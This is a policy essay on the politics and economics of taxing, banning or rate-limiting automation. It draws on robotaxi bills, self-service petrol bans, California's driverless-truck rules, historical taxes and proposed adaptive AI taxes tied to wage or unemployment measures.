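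Unions have had more success stopping laws that would allow driverless taxis. In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run them outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February after talks with legislators and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026).

Something similar happened in Massachusetts, with less publicity. The governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride-hailing through an economic development bill. It dropped the provision in the spring after objections from labour leaders, including those of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing a Boston Globe report).

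By May 2026, bills to widen the use of driverless vehicles had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) attributes this to groups tied to the labour organisations the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO. These groups campaigned on road safety and local control as well as jobs, so fear for jobs may not have decided every case. In Oregon, for instance, cities objected that electric robotaxis would pay no petrol tax towards the roads.

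Safety is a hard argument to make for banning driverless cars. Waymo estimates that its vehicles have about 80% fewer serious crashes than comparable human-driven ones. Understanding AI opposes the bans partly because independent traffic-safety experts find Waymo's research credible. A July 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate. If these findings hold, a city that keeps human drivers to save jobs will have more injuries on its roads than it would with driverless cars.

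### Why existing law usually survives

Existing rules stayed in place in both Minneapolis and New York. A majority of the Minneapolis council wanted a ban but didn't get it, and New York's governor wanted to allow driverless taxis but couldn't.

| Place | Proposed change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California | Require a human driver in heavy autonomous vehicles | Governor vetoed it in 2023 and 2024 |
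| Washington State | Require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle | Stayed in committee in 2025 |
| New York State | Allow driverless taxis outside New York City | Governor withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Massachusetts | Legalise driverless ride-hailing | Governor's office dropped it in spring 2026 |
| Minneapolis | Require a human monitor in every driverless taxi | Mayor vetoed it in October 2026 |

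A bill has to get through several stages, and its opponents need to stop it at only one. Suppose it must pass a committee, two chambers and a governor, with a 70% chance at each stage. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The present law stays in place the other 76% or so of the time, even though the bill is likely to pass any given stage.

This helped unions in New York, where Waymo needed new permission to run taxis without a human in the car. It hurt them in Minneapolis, because Minnesota has no state law on autonomous cars and the city had to create a new restriction. Waymo was still testing its cars there with people behind the wheel and had not started taking customers. The council was trying to act before any driver lost work, which is the best time to protect jobs, although it is hard to prove that early that they need protection.

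Most office work is more like Minneapolis than New York. An insurer needs no permit to replace its claims staff with AI, so a union has no permit application to block. New data centres are an exception, since they usually need planning permission.

Regulators can also change rules without a new law if legislators have left the decision to them. In 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo sell rides in San Francisco over city officials' objections. Newsom's vetoes similarly left state regulators free to allow driverless trucks, which the bills would have prohibited.

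### Places that tax robotaxis

A few places tax driverless rides, though not to protect drivers. Nevada charges 3% of the fare under a 2017 statute, *Imposition and amount of tax on autonomous vehicle network companies*. San Francisco voters approved a tax of 1.5% to 3.25% in 2019 that also applies to rides with human drivers. The San Francisco Treasurer says half the money goes to public transport and half to safer streets.

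Until the end of 2024, San Francisco's tax favoured electric robotaxis over petrol cars with drivers. The city taxed rides in zero-emission vehicles at 1.5% and unshared rides in petrol cars at 3.25%, which came to 30 cents and 65 cents on a $20 fare. Waymo's service grew quickly in the city, but the 35-cent difference probably didn't contribute.

The timing may have helped the tax pass, because few companies had reason to fight it. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that when California considered letting San Francisco tax driverless rides, no company in the state was selling them yet.

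Washington, D.C., is considering a tax and a cap on robotaxis. The original bill would have charged operators 15 cents a mile, which Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes as a way to deter empty cars from circling. The 9 November version cuts the fee to 7.5 cents and caps robotaxis at 200 per company and 800 citywide. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, adds that the bill would give ride-share drivers the right to bargain collectively. For three years, about a quarter of the revenue left after administrative costs would pay to retrain displaced drivers.

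The cap would protect far more driving jobs than the fee would. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* estimates that a Waymo car in California covers about 46,700 miles a year. At that mileage, the D.C. fee comes to $3,500 per car, much less than a driver's annual pay. The fee would raise about $2.8 million from all 800 cars, including at most $700,000 for retraining. If a monitor earned $15 an hour and the car averaged 15 miles an hour, the Minneapolis rule would have cost at least $1 a mile, about 13 times the D.C. fee.

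The D.C. bill also shows why companies might accept a tax that comes with the permission they need to operate. An AI supplier that can already sell to every employer has no similar reason to accept a token tax.

### What the public supports

Polls show support for taxing AI, but the questions often make the tax sound attractive. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll of registered voters in presidential battleground states, in which 64% supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. A June poll by the progressive group Working Families Power found that 69% of working-class voters favoured taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers. The second question names an unpopular payer and a popular use for the money. Support could be lower for a tax described as an extra charge on every business that uses AI, though the two taxes would cover many of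 the same firms.

Support for legal limits is just as sensitive to wording. In a May 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 US adults, 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, while 41% thought businesses were justified in automating if machines did better work at lower cost. But 85% favoured restricting machines to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people. More people supported this rule even though it is stricter and, taken literally, would forbid most office automation. Many of them were probably responding to the idea of sparing workers from dangerous jobs.

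Americans in the same survey were more divided on compensation. They split almost evenly on whether the government should look after displaced workers even if that meant much higher taxes. The result would probably have been different if the question had not mentioned taxes.

Studies in Spain and the United States suggest that worry about automation doesn't automatically create demand for compensation. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo, Manzano and colleagues used surveys and an experiment with Spanish workers. Those who worried about losing work to technology were no more likely to want compensation, but they preferred policies that slowed technological change. In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs but did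 not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

These studies predate the current wave of AI, and opinion may have changed since. If workers still think this way, a politician may win more of their support by promising to protect their jobs than by promising to compensate them if they lose them.

Fear of a technology can also build support for a ban, even among people who aren't worried about jobs. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited by Rogelberg, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. This discomfort helps a union campaigning against robotaxis, but a union that represents bookkeepers has no similar advantage, because few customers are afraid of accounting software.

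### Who gains, who pays and who notices

Economists often explain the appeal of bans by pointing out that a few people each gain a lot while many people each lose a little. Suppose that keeping driverless cars out of Massachusetts is worth $5,000 a year to each of the union's 70,000 drivers and costs each of the state's roughly seven million residents $50. Both totals are $350 million. A driver will attend a hearing or change their vote over $5,000, but hardly anyone will do so over $50. The drivers might therefore win the ban even if it cost residents twice as much as the drivers gained.

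Massachusetts fits this explanation well. Discussing the governor's decision, Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc". California and Minneapolis fit it less well, because organised workers won over the legislature in one and the council in the other but still lost to a veto. Waymo is organised too, and it stands to lose a whole market. A governor or mayor also answers to everyone in the state or city, including people who want to ride in driverless cars.

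The same logic leaves out young people who can't find a first job. They don't belong to a union, and they may not know which employer would have hired them. The successful bans mostly protect established professions and public employees instead.

The cost of a ban is also harder to see than the cost of a tax. A token tax has a published rate and could appear on an invoice, but if a city never allows robotaxis, residents don't see how much they would have saved on rides. Visibility alone can't explain why AI taxes have stalled, though, because legislators do pass visible taxes on technology. In 2026, Illinois enacted taxes on targeted advertising, social media platforms, cryptocurrency and prediction markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Taxes and Tech Rules Proliferate Across States* (2026).

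The number of firms that object may matter more. Illinois's therapy law mainly threatened companies that sell chatbots as therapists, while a token tax would raise costs for banks, hospitals and shops as well as AI suppliers. Steyer's campaign said his version would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". That might reassure voters, but it would give every large company that uses AI a reason to oppose him. Newsom vetoed the broadest of the California bills, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted automated personnel decisions across many industries.

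A tax has a political advantage over a ban because it raises money to share out. The D.C. bill would fund public transport, services for disabled people and retraining, so groups with no stake in driving jobs have a reason to support it. Casar's bill would similarly pay for new jobs. These benefits are only promises so far, while the companies that would pay the tax already know roughly what it would cost them.

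Subsidies avoid most of this opposition. New Jersey lawmakers have proposed a tax credit of up to $750,000 for employers that adopt AI without cutting staff, and Newsom signed an order in May 2026 to explore subsidies for companies that keep workers, The Decoder reports. An employer that would lose a $5,000 credit by replacing a worker has the same incentive to keep that worker as one that would owe a $5,000 tax. But taxpayers pay for the credit, including for workers the employer would have kept anyway.

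In Congress, the two parties have so far agreed mainly on policies that don't restrict employers. The sponsors of the AI taxes on Osmonbekov's list are all Democrats except Sanders, an independent who votes with them. The list's bipartisan bills would track AI layoffs, study retraining or give employers a tax credit for teaching workers AI skills.

### Legal obstacles

The White House opposes state rules that it thinks hold back AI. By October 2025, the Trump administration had threatened to cut funding to states with such rules, Bloomberg Government reported. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Earlier in 2025, Congress had considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove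 it from a budget bill.

Even an order that doesn't survive in court could discourage a state that depends on federal money. States are probably safest when they license an occupation or manage their own employees, since they have long had both powers. Most of the bans now in force rely on one of these powers. A state tax that applied only to AI sold online would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids taxes that discriminate against electronic commerce.

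Cities have less power than states. In California, only the state can regulate autonomous vehicles, so San Francisco's supervisors could resist them only indirectly. In 2023, they rejected a 44-space car park that Waymo wanted to build, after a retired Teamster warned that the company might later use the site for automated deliveries. The board later urged the state to require human oversight of driverless deliveries, citing job preservation as one reason.

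Voting rules can favour either policy. In California, a state tax increase needs two-thirds of both houses, while an ordinary ban needs only a majority. In the US Senate, a tax can pass with a simple majority as part of a budget reconciliation bill, but a ban would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. European Union tax laws generally need the agreement of every member state, so a single government could block an EU-wide robot tax. Most other EU laws need only a qualified majority, so under those rules no country could block a ban on its own.

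## Adjusting and ending the policy

Any policy on the pace of automation rests on forecasts, and a government whose forecasts prove wrong will want to change it. Repealing a tax or ban may not undo all of its effects, so changing the law is only part of the problem. Many people assume that this part is easy for taxes but not for bans.

### Laws and their effects

A legislature can raise or lower a tax rate by a percentage point, and it can relax a ban one region or occupation at a time. A government that does nothing keeps the most legal freedom, since it can still pass a tax or a ban later.

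Ending a tax or ban reverses only some of its effects. If the policy stopped an insurer from replacing its claims staff with AI, the insurer can replace them once the policy ends, but the benefits lost in the meantime don't come back. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, a city that bans them for ten years can't undo the injuries they would have prevented.

A reserved occupation also keeps adding new people to protect. In the made-up occupation of 100,000 workers, 4% leave each year, and employers replace them under a ban. After ten years, about 33,500 of the workers will have joined since the ban began. Ending the ban would then displace people who chose the job partly because the law protected it.

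Having no tax or ban can be the hardest choice to undo. Suppose AI halves the same occupation in three years, and employers later want the workers back because the AI makes too many mistakes. If colleges still train 4,000 people a year and 4% of workers still leave each year, the workforce would take 17 years to grow from 50,000 to 75,000, and longer if the colleges had closed their courses. By then, many of the people laid off would have retired or spent years on lower pay.

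This argument for acting early is much stronger for some jobs than for others. An employer can train a new call-centre worker in weeks, but a surgeon needs more than a decade of training.

### Self-service petrol in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, officially for fire safety, but the ban also ended a price war. Irving Reingold had opened a self-service station and, by his own account, charged 18.9 cents a gallon when other stations charged 21.9 cents. Competing station owners then persuaded the legislature to outlaw self-service. Oregon followed in 1951. Its statute lists many reasons, mostly about safety, but one is that self-service contributes to unemployment, "particularly among young people".

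Bans on self-service gas probably preserved jobs. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) used US census records from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable full-service stations. But drivers paid higher prices under the bans. The economist Vitor Melo estimated that prices fell by about 4 cents a gallon in the rural Oregon counties that allowed self-service in 2018. At a station selling 100,000 gallons a month, that is $48,000 a year, roughly the cost of one full-time attendant.

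Oregon took decades to lift its ban on self-service gasoline. Voters rejected repeal in 1982. A 2015 law allowed self-service at night in thinly populated counties, and another allowed it there all day from 2018. The state also suspended the ban during the pandemic and in extreme heat. In August 2023, Oregon allowed self-service everywhere but in effect capped it in the more populous counties, where stations must still staff at least half their pumps and charge the same price at all of them.

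A shortage of workers explains the change better than new evidence about fires does. Drivers in 48 other states had been filling their own tanks for decades, so the evidence about fires wasn't new. But stations that couldn't hire attendants now had to close pumps, so the ban was costing their owners sales. Lifting a ban is also less painful when the workers it protected can easily find other jobs.

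New Jersey's station owners had the same complaint. In 2022, their trade association backed a bill to allow self-service alongside full service, but the bill failed. Customers had become the ban's main defenders. In a Rutgers-Eagleton poll that year, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred having someone else pump their petrol. Until 2016, the state's unusually low petrol tax had also kept prices down, which made the cost of the attendants hard to notice.

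### Driverless trucks in California

California's ban on heavy driverless trucks had lasted about a decade, but ending it was faster because regulators could lift it without a new law. According to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), California was the only state with such a ban, partly because unions had long objected that the trucks would displace drivers. Lifting the ban still took 20 months. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones* traces the process from August 2024, through a public hearing and three rounds of public comment in 2025 and 2026, to final approval on 28 April 2026.

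California's new rules let autonomous trucks onto the roads in stages. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sets a minimum of 500,000 miles for each testing stage. If each truck covers 100,000 miles a year, a company with five trucks needs a year for each stage, while one with 50 needs about five weeks. The requirement therefore does little to slow a large company's replacement of drivers. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, but only for public safety.

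The Teamsters sued on 5 August to restore the ban. Teamsters California (2026) argues that the DMV avoided a full study of the economic effects by using a shortcut meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV estimated a cost of $5.8 million and expected no job losses. The union puts the direct first-year cost at almost $288 million and says the trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs.

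Its $288 million is mostly money that truck companies would invest in California, so it doesn't measure harm to drivers. But the rule about studies covers benefits as well as costs, so large investments would count. Dalton (2026), in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it*, accepts that the union may be right about the procedure but objects that it wants the court to repeal the rules rather than order the missing study. If the union won, the DMV could still carry out the study and adopt similar rules again.

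Days after the union sued, the state issued its first test permits, to Aurora and Kodiak. Kodiak put a handful of trucks on the road, each with a safety driver, according to The Next Web's *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* (2026). So drivers have kept their jobs so far, and a court could restore the ban before the trucks displace many of them.

The ban did less to slow the technology. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* notes that many Californian companies tested their trucks in states such as Texas instead. By the time California opened its roads, the technology was more advanced than when the state had banned it. A state ban can give workers time, but the threat to their jobs may grow during that time.

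### Australia's carbon price and Britain's window tax

Australia began charging its largest polluters A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide on 1 July 2012. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax" and won the election in September 2013. His government repealed the tax in July 2014, with effect from the first of that month.

The government had used much of the revenue from the carbon price to cut income tax and raise pensions. Abbott let households keep most of this compensation, so the risk of losing it gave them little reason to vote to keep the carbon price. Electricity companies and mines had a clear reason to oppose it, while the people who would benefit from a cooler climate were scattered around the world, and many were not yet born.

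Repealing Australia's carbon price restored the incentive to burn coal but didn't undo the emissions cuts already made. In *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions*, O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014) estimated that the policy had cut emissions by 11 to 17 million tonnes over its two years. An automation tax repealed after two years would have a less lasting effect, because firms could then make any layoffs it had delayed all at once.

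Britain taxed windows from 1696 to 1851. Under the rates set in 1747, a house owed nothing for its windows until it had ten, when it owed sixpence for each, or five shillings in all. In *The Window Tax*, Oates and Schwab (2015) found that unusually many houses in the records they studied had exactly 9, 14 or 19 windows, just below the points where the rate rose. People bricked up windows or built houses with too few, and doctors blamed the dark, airless rooms for disease.

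The government kept the window tax because it needed the money. In 1784, it raised the tax to pay for a large cut in the duty on tea, so ending the window tax would also have meant replacing the revenue lost from tea. By 1851, Parliament could replace the window tax with an income tax, revived in 1842, and a new tax on houses.

An automation tax could become just as hard to give up. Brookings' *Future tax policy* points out that AI may shrink the tax base of wages and salaries at a time when the safety net needs more money. If a token tax paid for pensions, a government would hesitate to end it even after displaced workers had found new jobs. It would also have a reason to welcome more automation, because more AI use would bring in more tax. Spending the money on temporary retraining reduces this danger, since less retraining is needed as displacement slows.

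In these cases, taxes were not always easier to end than bans. One tax lasted two years and the other 155, while the bans lasted about a decade in California, 72 years in Oregon and at least 77 in New Jersey. Five well-known cases can't show which kind of policy usually lasts longer, but they suggest that a policy lasts when an organised group or a treasury would lose from its repeal. None of the five ended because it reached a set end date.

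### A tax that adjusts itself

Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, propose a way to adjust a tax without a new political fight each time. Their *adaptive rule*, a policy whose strength changes automatically with a published measure, has four steps:

1. The government removes the existing difference between taxes on labour and taxes on capital, so that the tax code no longer favours machines.
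2. It adds a national sales tax on the use of AI.
3. An independent labour-market body tracks real wages, meaning wages after inflation, or the unemployment that AI causes.
4. The body taxes AI when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise.

The rule slows automation when wages fall, as they would if AI mainly replaced workers, and speeds it up when wages rise, as they would if AI mainly made workers more productive. The rationale is that nobody knows which will happen, and under this rule a government doesn't have to predict it.

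Choi and Connell extended an established economic model of automation to compare fixed policies with an adaptive rule. A fixed tax designed for a world where AI replaces workers did a lot of damage if AI helped them instead, as did a fixed policy designed for AI that helps workers if AI replaced them. Of the policies they compared, only the adaptive rule made people better off in both cases.

The lost-customers example shows why a fixed tax is risky. When displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, a $6 tax leaves firms 90 cents per task better off than no policy, if they get the revenue back. But if the workers move to jobs that pay 20% more, the same tax leaves firms $1.41 per task worse off. Under a rule that set the right rate in each case, firms would gain 90 cents per task in the first and 7 cents in the second, where the right rate is a small subsidy.

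Even an imprecise tax helps. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the loss in their model grows with the square of the error in the rate. In the first situation, a $3 tax is half the correct size but still recovers three quarters of the 90 cents.

Choi and Connell also think the rule could unite people who want to slow AI with people who want to speed it up. Jensen Huang, who expects AI to create jobs, should expect a subsidy, while Gates should expect a tax. Each could support the rule because he believes his own forecast. This would work only if both sides trusted the measure, and recent US figures show why they might not.

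### Wages can mislead

In April 2020, the worst month for US employment since the Great Depression, employers cut about 20 million jobs, yet average real hourly earnings rose by more than 5% from the month before. Low-paid workers lost the most jobs, which raised the average for those still employed. A rule tied to this average would have subsidised automation that month.

AI could produce the same error. If firms stop hiring junior staff, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues think is already happening, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. A better measure would divide the country's total wages by its number of working-age adults, including those without a job.

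Real wages can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Average real hourly earnings fell by 3.6% in the year to June 2022 because prices rose faster than pay. The rule would have taxed AI heavily that summer, months before ChatGPT appeared.

Counting only the unemployment that AI causes would avoid this problem, but economists don't agree on how to identify that unemployment, as their dispute over young workers shows. An independent body could estimate AI's share by comparing occupations, but companies that owed the tax would challenge its estimates.

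Misjudging why jobs are scarce may matter less than it seems, because losing a job to a machine does more harm when there are few other jobs, whatever the reason. That could justify a higher tax in any downturn, but it is a weak reason for a subsidy in every boom, since wages can rise while AI is displacing workers in a few occupations.

Official figures also change after publication. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced a preliminary revision that removed 911,000 jobs from its count for March 2025. A tax based on the earlier count would have been too low for months. The body could average several months of data and adjust the next rate to correct past errors, but both would make the tax slower to respond.

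The model of Growiec and colleagues points to a different signal, the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Surveys of jobseekers might detect this before wages fall. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* would act much later, imposing a tax only after six straight months of job disruption at levels not seen since the Great Depression. Even the pandemic would not have met that test on unemployment alone, because the rate had fallen below 10% by the fifth month. Such a tax would begin too late to prevent most of the layoffs.

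### Who sets the rate

An independent body would still face political pressure. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. If businesses spent $100 billion a year on AI, each percentage point of tax would raise about $1 billion a year, so AI suppliers would have a strong reason to lobby the people who set the rate. A government short of money might also press for a higher rate, and would resist paying a subsidy.

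Legislators could reduce the pressure by writing the formula into the law, along with a maximum and minimum rate. The body would then only have to calculate the figures. Such limits might also help the policy survive a court challenge. In 2025, the US Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission keep setting a charge on telephone companies because Congress had sufficiently guided how the agency set it. But the body couldn't correct a fixed formula that followed the wrong measure.

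A less ambitious version would only impose a tax, like Casar's token tax, which rises with unemployment. This avoids paying AI companies when wages rise, but gives people who expect AI to help workers less reason to support the policy.

### An indexed tax beside a ban that loosens

To see how an automatic tax differs from a ban that the government relaxes on a schedule, suppose that in the occupation of 100,000 workers, AI becomes able to do another 10,000 jobs each year for five years. Within each group of 10,000, the yearly saving from replacing a worker is spread evenly from $0 to $50,000.

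For each replaced job, employers pay a yearly tax of $10,000 for every percentage point by which the country's unemployment rate exceeded 4% the previous year. The alternative is a ban with a quota that lets employers replace 4,000 workers in the first year and 2,000 more each year after. Employers replace workers as soon as doing so is profitable and never rehire them.

| Year | Unemployment that year | Tax per replaced job | Jobs replaced under the tax | Jobs replaced under the quota |
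|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $0 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 7% | $10,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 6% | $30,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 4% | $20,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 4% | $0 | 20,000 | 12,000 |

The tax is based on the previous year's unemployment, so it peaks a year after unemployment does. In the second year, when unemployment is highest, the tax prevents only 2,000 replacements. When it falls to zero in the fifth year, employers replace all the workers they had kept because of it, as well as the newest 10,000. If the law let the tax fall by no more than $10,000 a year, employers would replace 12,000 workers in the fifth year instead of 20,000.

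The quota avoids that surge and lets everyone know in advance how many jobs will go. A worker could plan to retrain in the third year, and a college could add places in time. But the quota does not adjust to the economy. In the third year, when unemployment is still 6%, it allows 8,000 replacements, twice as many as the tax does.

A government could combine the strengths of both by pausing the increase in the quota whenever unemployment rose above a set level. Holding the quota at 4,000 in the second and third years would have let 6,000 more workers keep their jobs during the downturn. The pause should apply only to new replacements, because employers can't easily restore jobs they have already cut.

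### End dates and reviews

Existing law normally has an advantage because opponents have to get a repeal bill through every stage of the legislature. An end date removes that advantage by requiring supporters to get a renewal bill through the same stages.

But lawmakers can keep renewing a temporary policy that has powerful supporters. Congress introduced bonus depreciation, the tax break for equipment, as a temporary measure in 2002, extended it repeatedly, and made the full write-off permanent in 2025. An end date would probably threaten a token tax more than a union-backed ban, because the firms that pay the tax would oppose its renewal. New York's protection for public employees, which expires in July 2028, will be an early test of whether lawmakers renew such policies.

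Letting a policy expire as the workers it protects retire can work better than setting an end date. A rule that protects only factory workers who are already over 50 covers fewer people each year, and no new group comes to depend on it. The robot tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model falls to zero for the same reason. This approach doesn't suit work that a government wants to reserve for people permanently, such as jury service, because the ban isn't meant to protect anyone's career.

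A review helps only if it can change the outcome, and Boston's proposed study of driverless taxis could not. A stronger review clause would specify what is measured, on what date, and what happens if legislators do nothing. For example, a law could turn a ban on AI claims handlers into a quota after three years, keeping the ban only if fewer than half of the displaced workers in similar jobs had found work at comparable pay.

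### Phase-ins

A gradual start gives firms time to prepare, but some will use that time to automate before the policy applies. Suppose a government announces a 10% tax on automation systems, starting next year. An insurer that had planned to buy a $60,000 system next year can save $6,000 in tax by buying it now. Borrowing the money a year earlier costs $4,800 at 8% interest, so the tax makes the insurer automate sooner.

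A yearly tax on use avoids most of this rush, since the insurer pays it no matter when it bought the system. The tax can start low and rise on a published schedule, which gives employers time to retrain their staff. A ban that exempts existing systems also encourages a rush, and the exemption is worth far more than $6,000 to the insurer. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting only systems in use on the day they announce the ban.

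It is also important to phase a policy out gradually, because if a ban ends overnight, employers can prepare their systems in advance and replace everyone on the first day. Ending a ban at different times in rural and urban counties, as Oregon did, or setting a quota that rises each year would spread those layoffs over a longer period.

### When firms expect repeal

O'Gorman and Jotzo concluded that Australia's carbon price probably had a limited effect on investment in power stations, because companies doubted it would last. A power station runs for decades, so a tax that might end after two years gives companies little reason to build a cleaner one.

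With automation, the expectation of repeal affects investment in people. Suppose the insurer would save $45,000 a year by replacing a claims handler with a $60,000 system that lasts five years, but would owe a tax of $40,000 a year for doing so. The system would save only $25,000 over its life after tax, so the insurer keeps the claims handler. If it expects repeal in two years, it delays the layoff until then, because using the system sooner would save $5,000 a year after tax but use up $12,000 of the system's value each year.

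If the claims handler leaves during those two years, the insurer has little reason to train someone new. It might use temporary staff or let customers wait. A ban that looks likely to end has the same weakness. Young people are hurt first, because they need an employer willing to train them. They may also avoid preparing for a job the law might soon stop protecting.

Lifting a ban can also have less effect if companies doubt that the decision will last. Xavier Becerra promised during his campaign for governor to reverse California's truck rules. A truck company that took the promise seriously might test a few vehicles but put off building a depot until the courts and the new governor had decided.

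Firms can lobby for repeal. If the insurer could replace 1,000 claims handlers, ending the tax would be worth about $33 million a year to it after the cost of the systems. Raising the chance of repeal by one percentage point would therefore be worth about $330,000 a year, enough to pay for a lobbyist. This gives firms a strong reason to fight any tax high enough to preserve many jobs, and a tax too low for them to fight may preserve very few.
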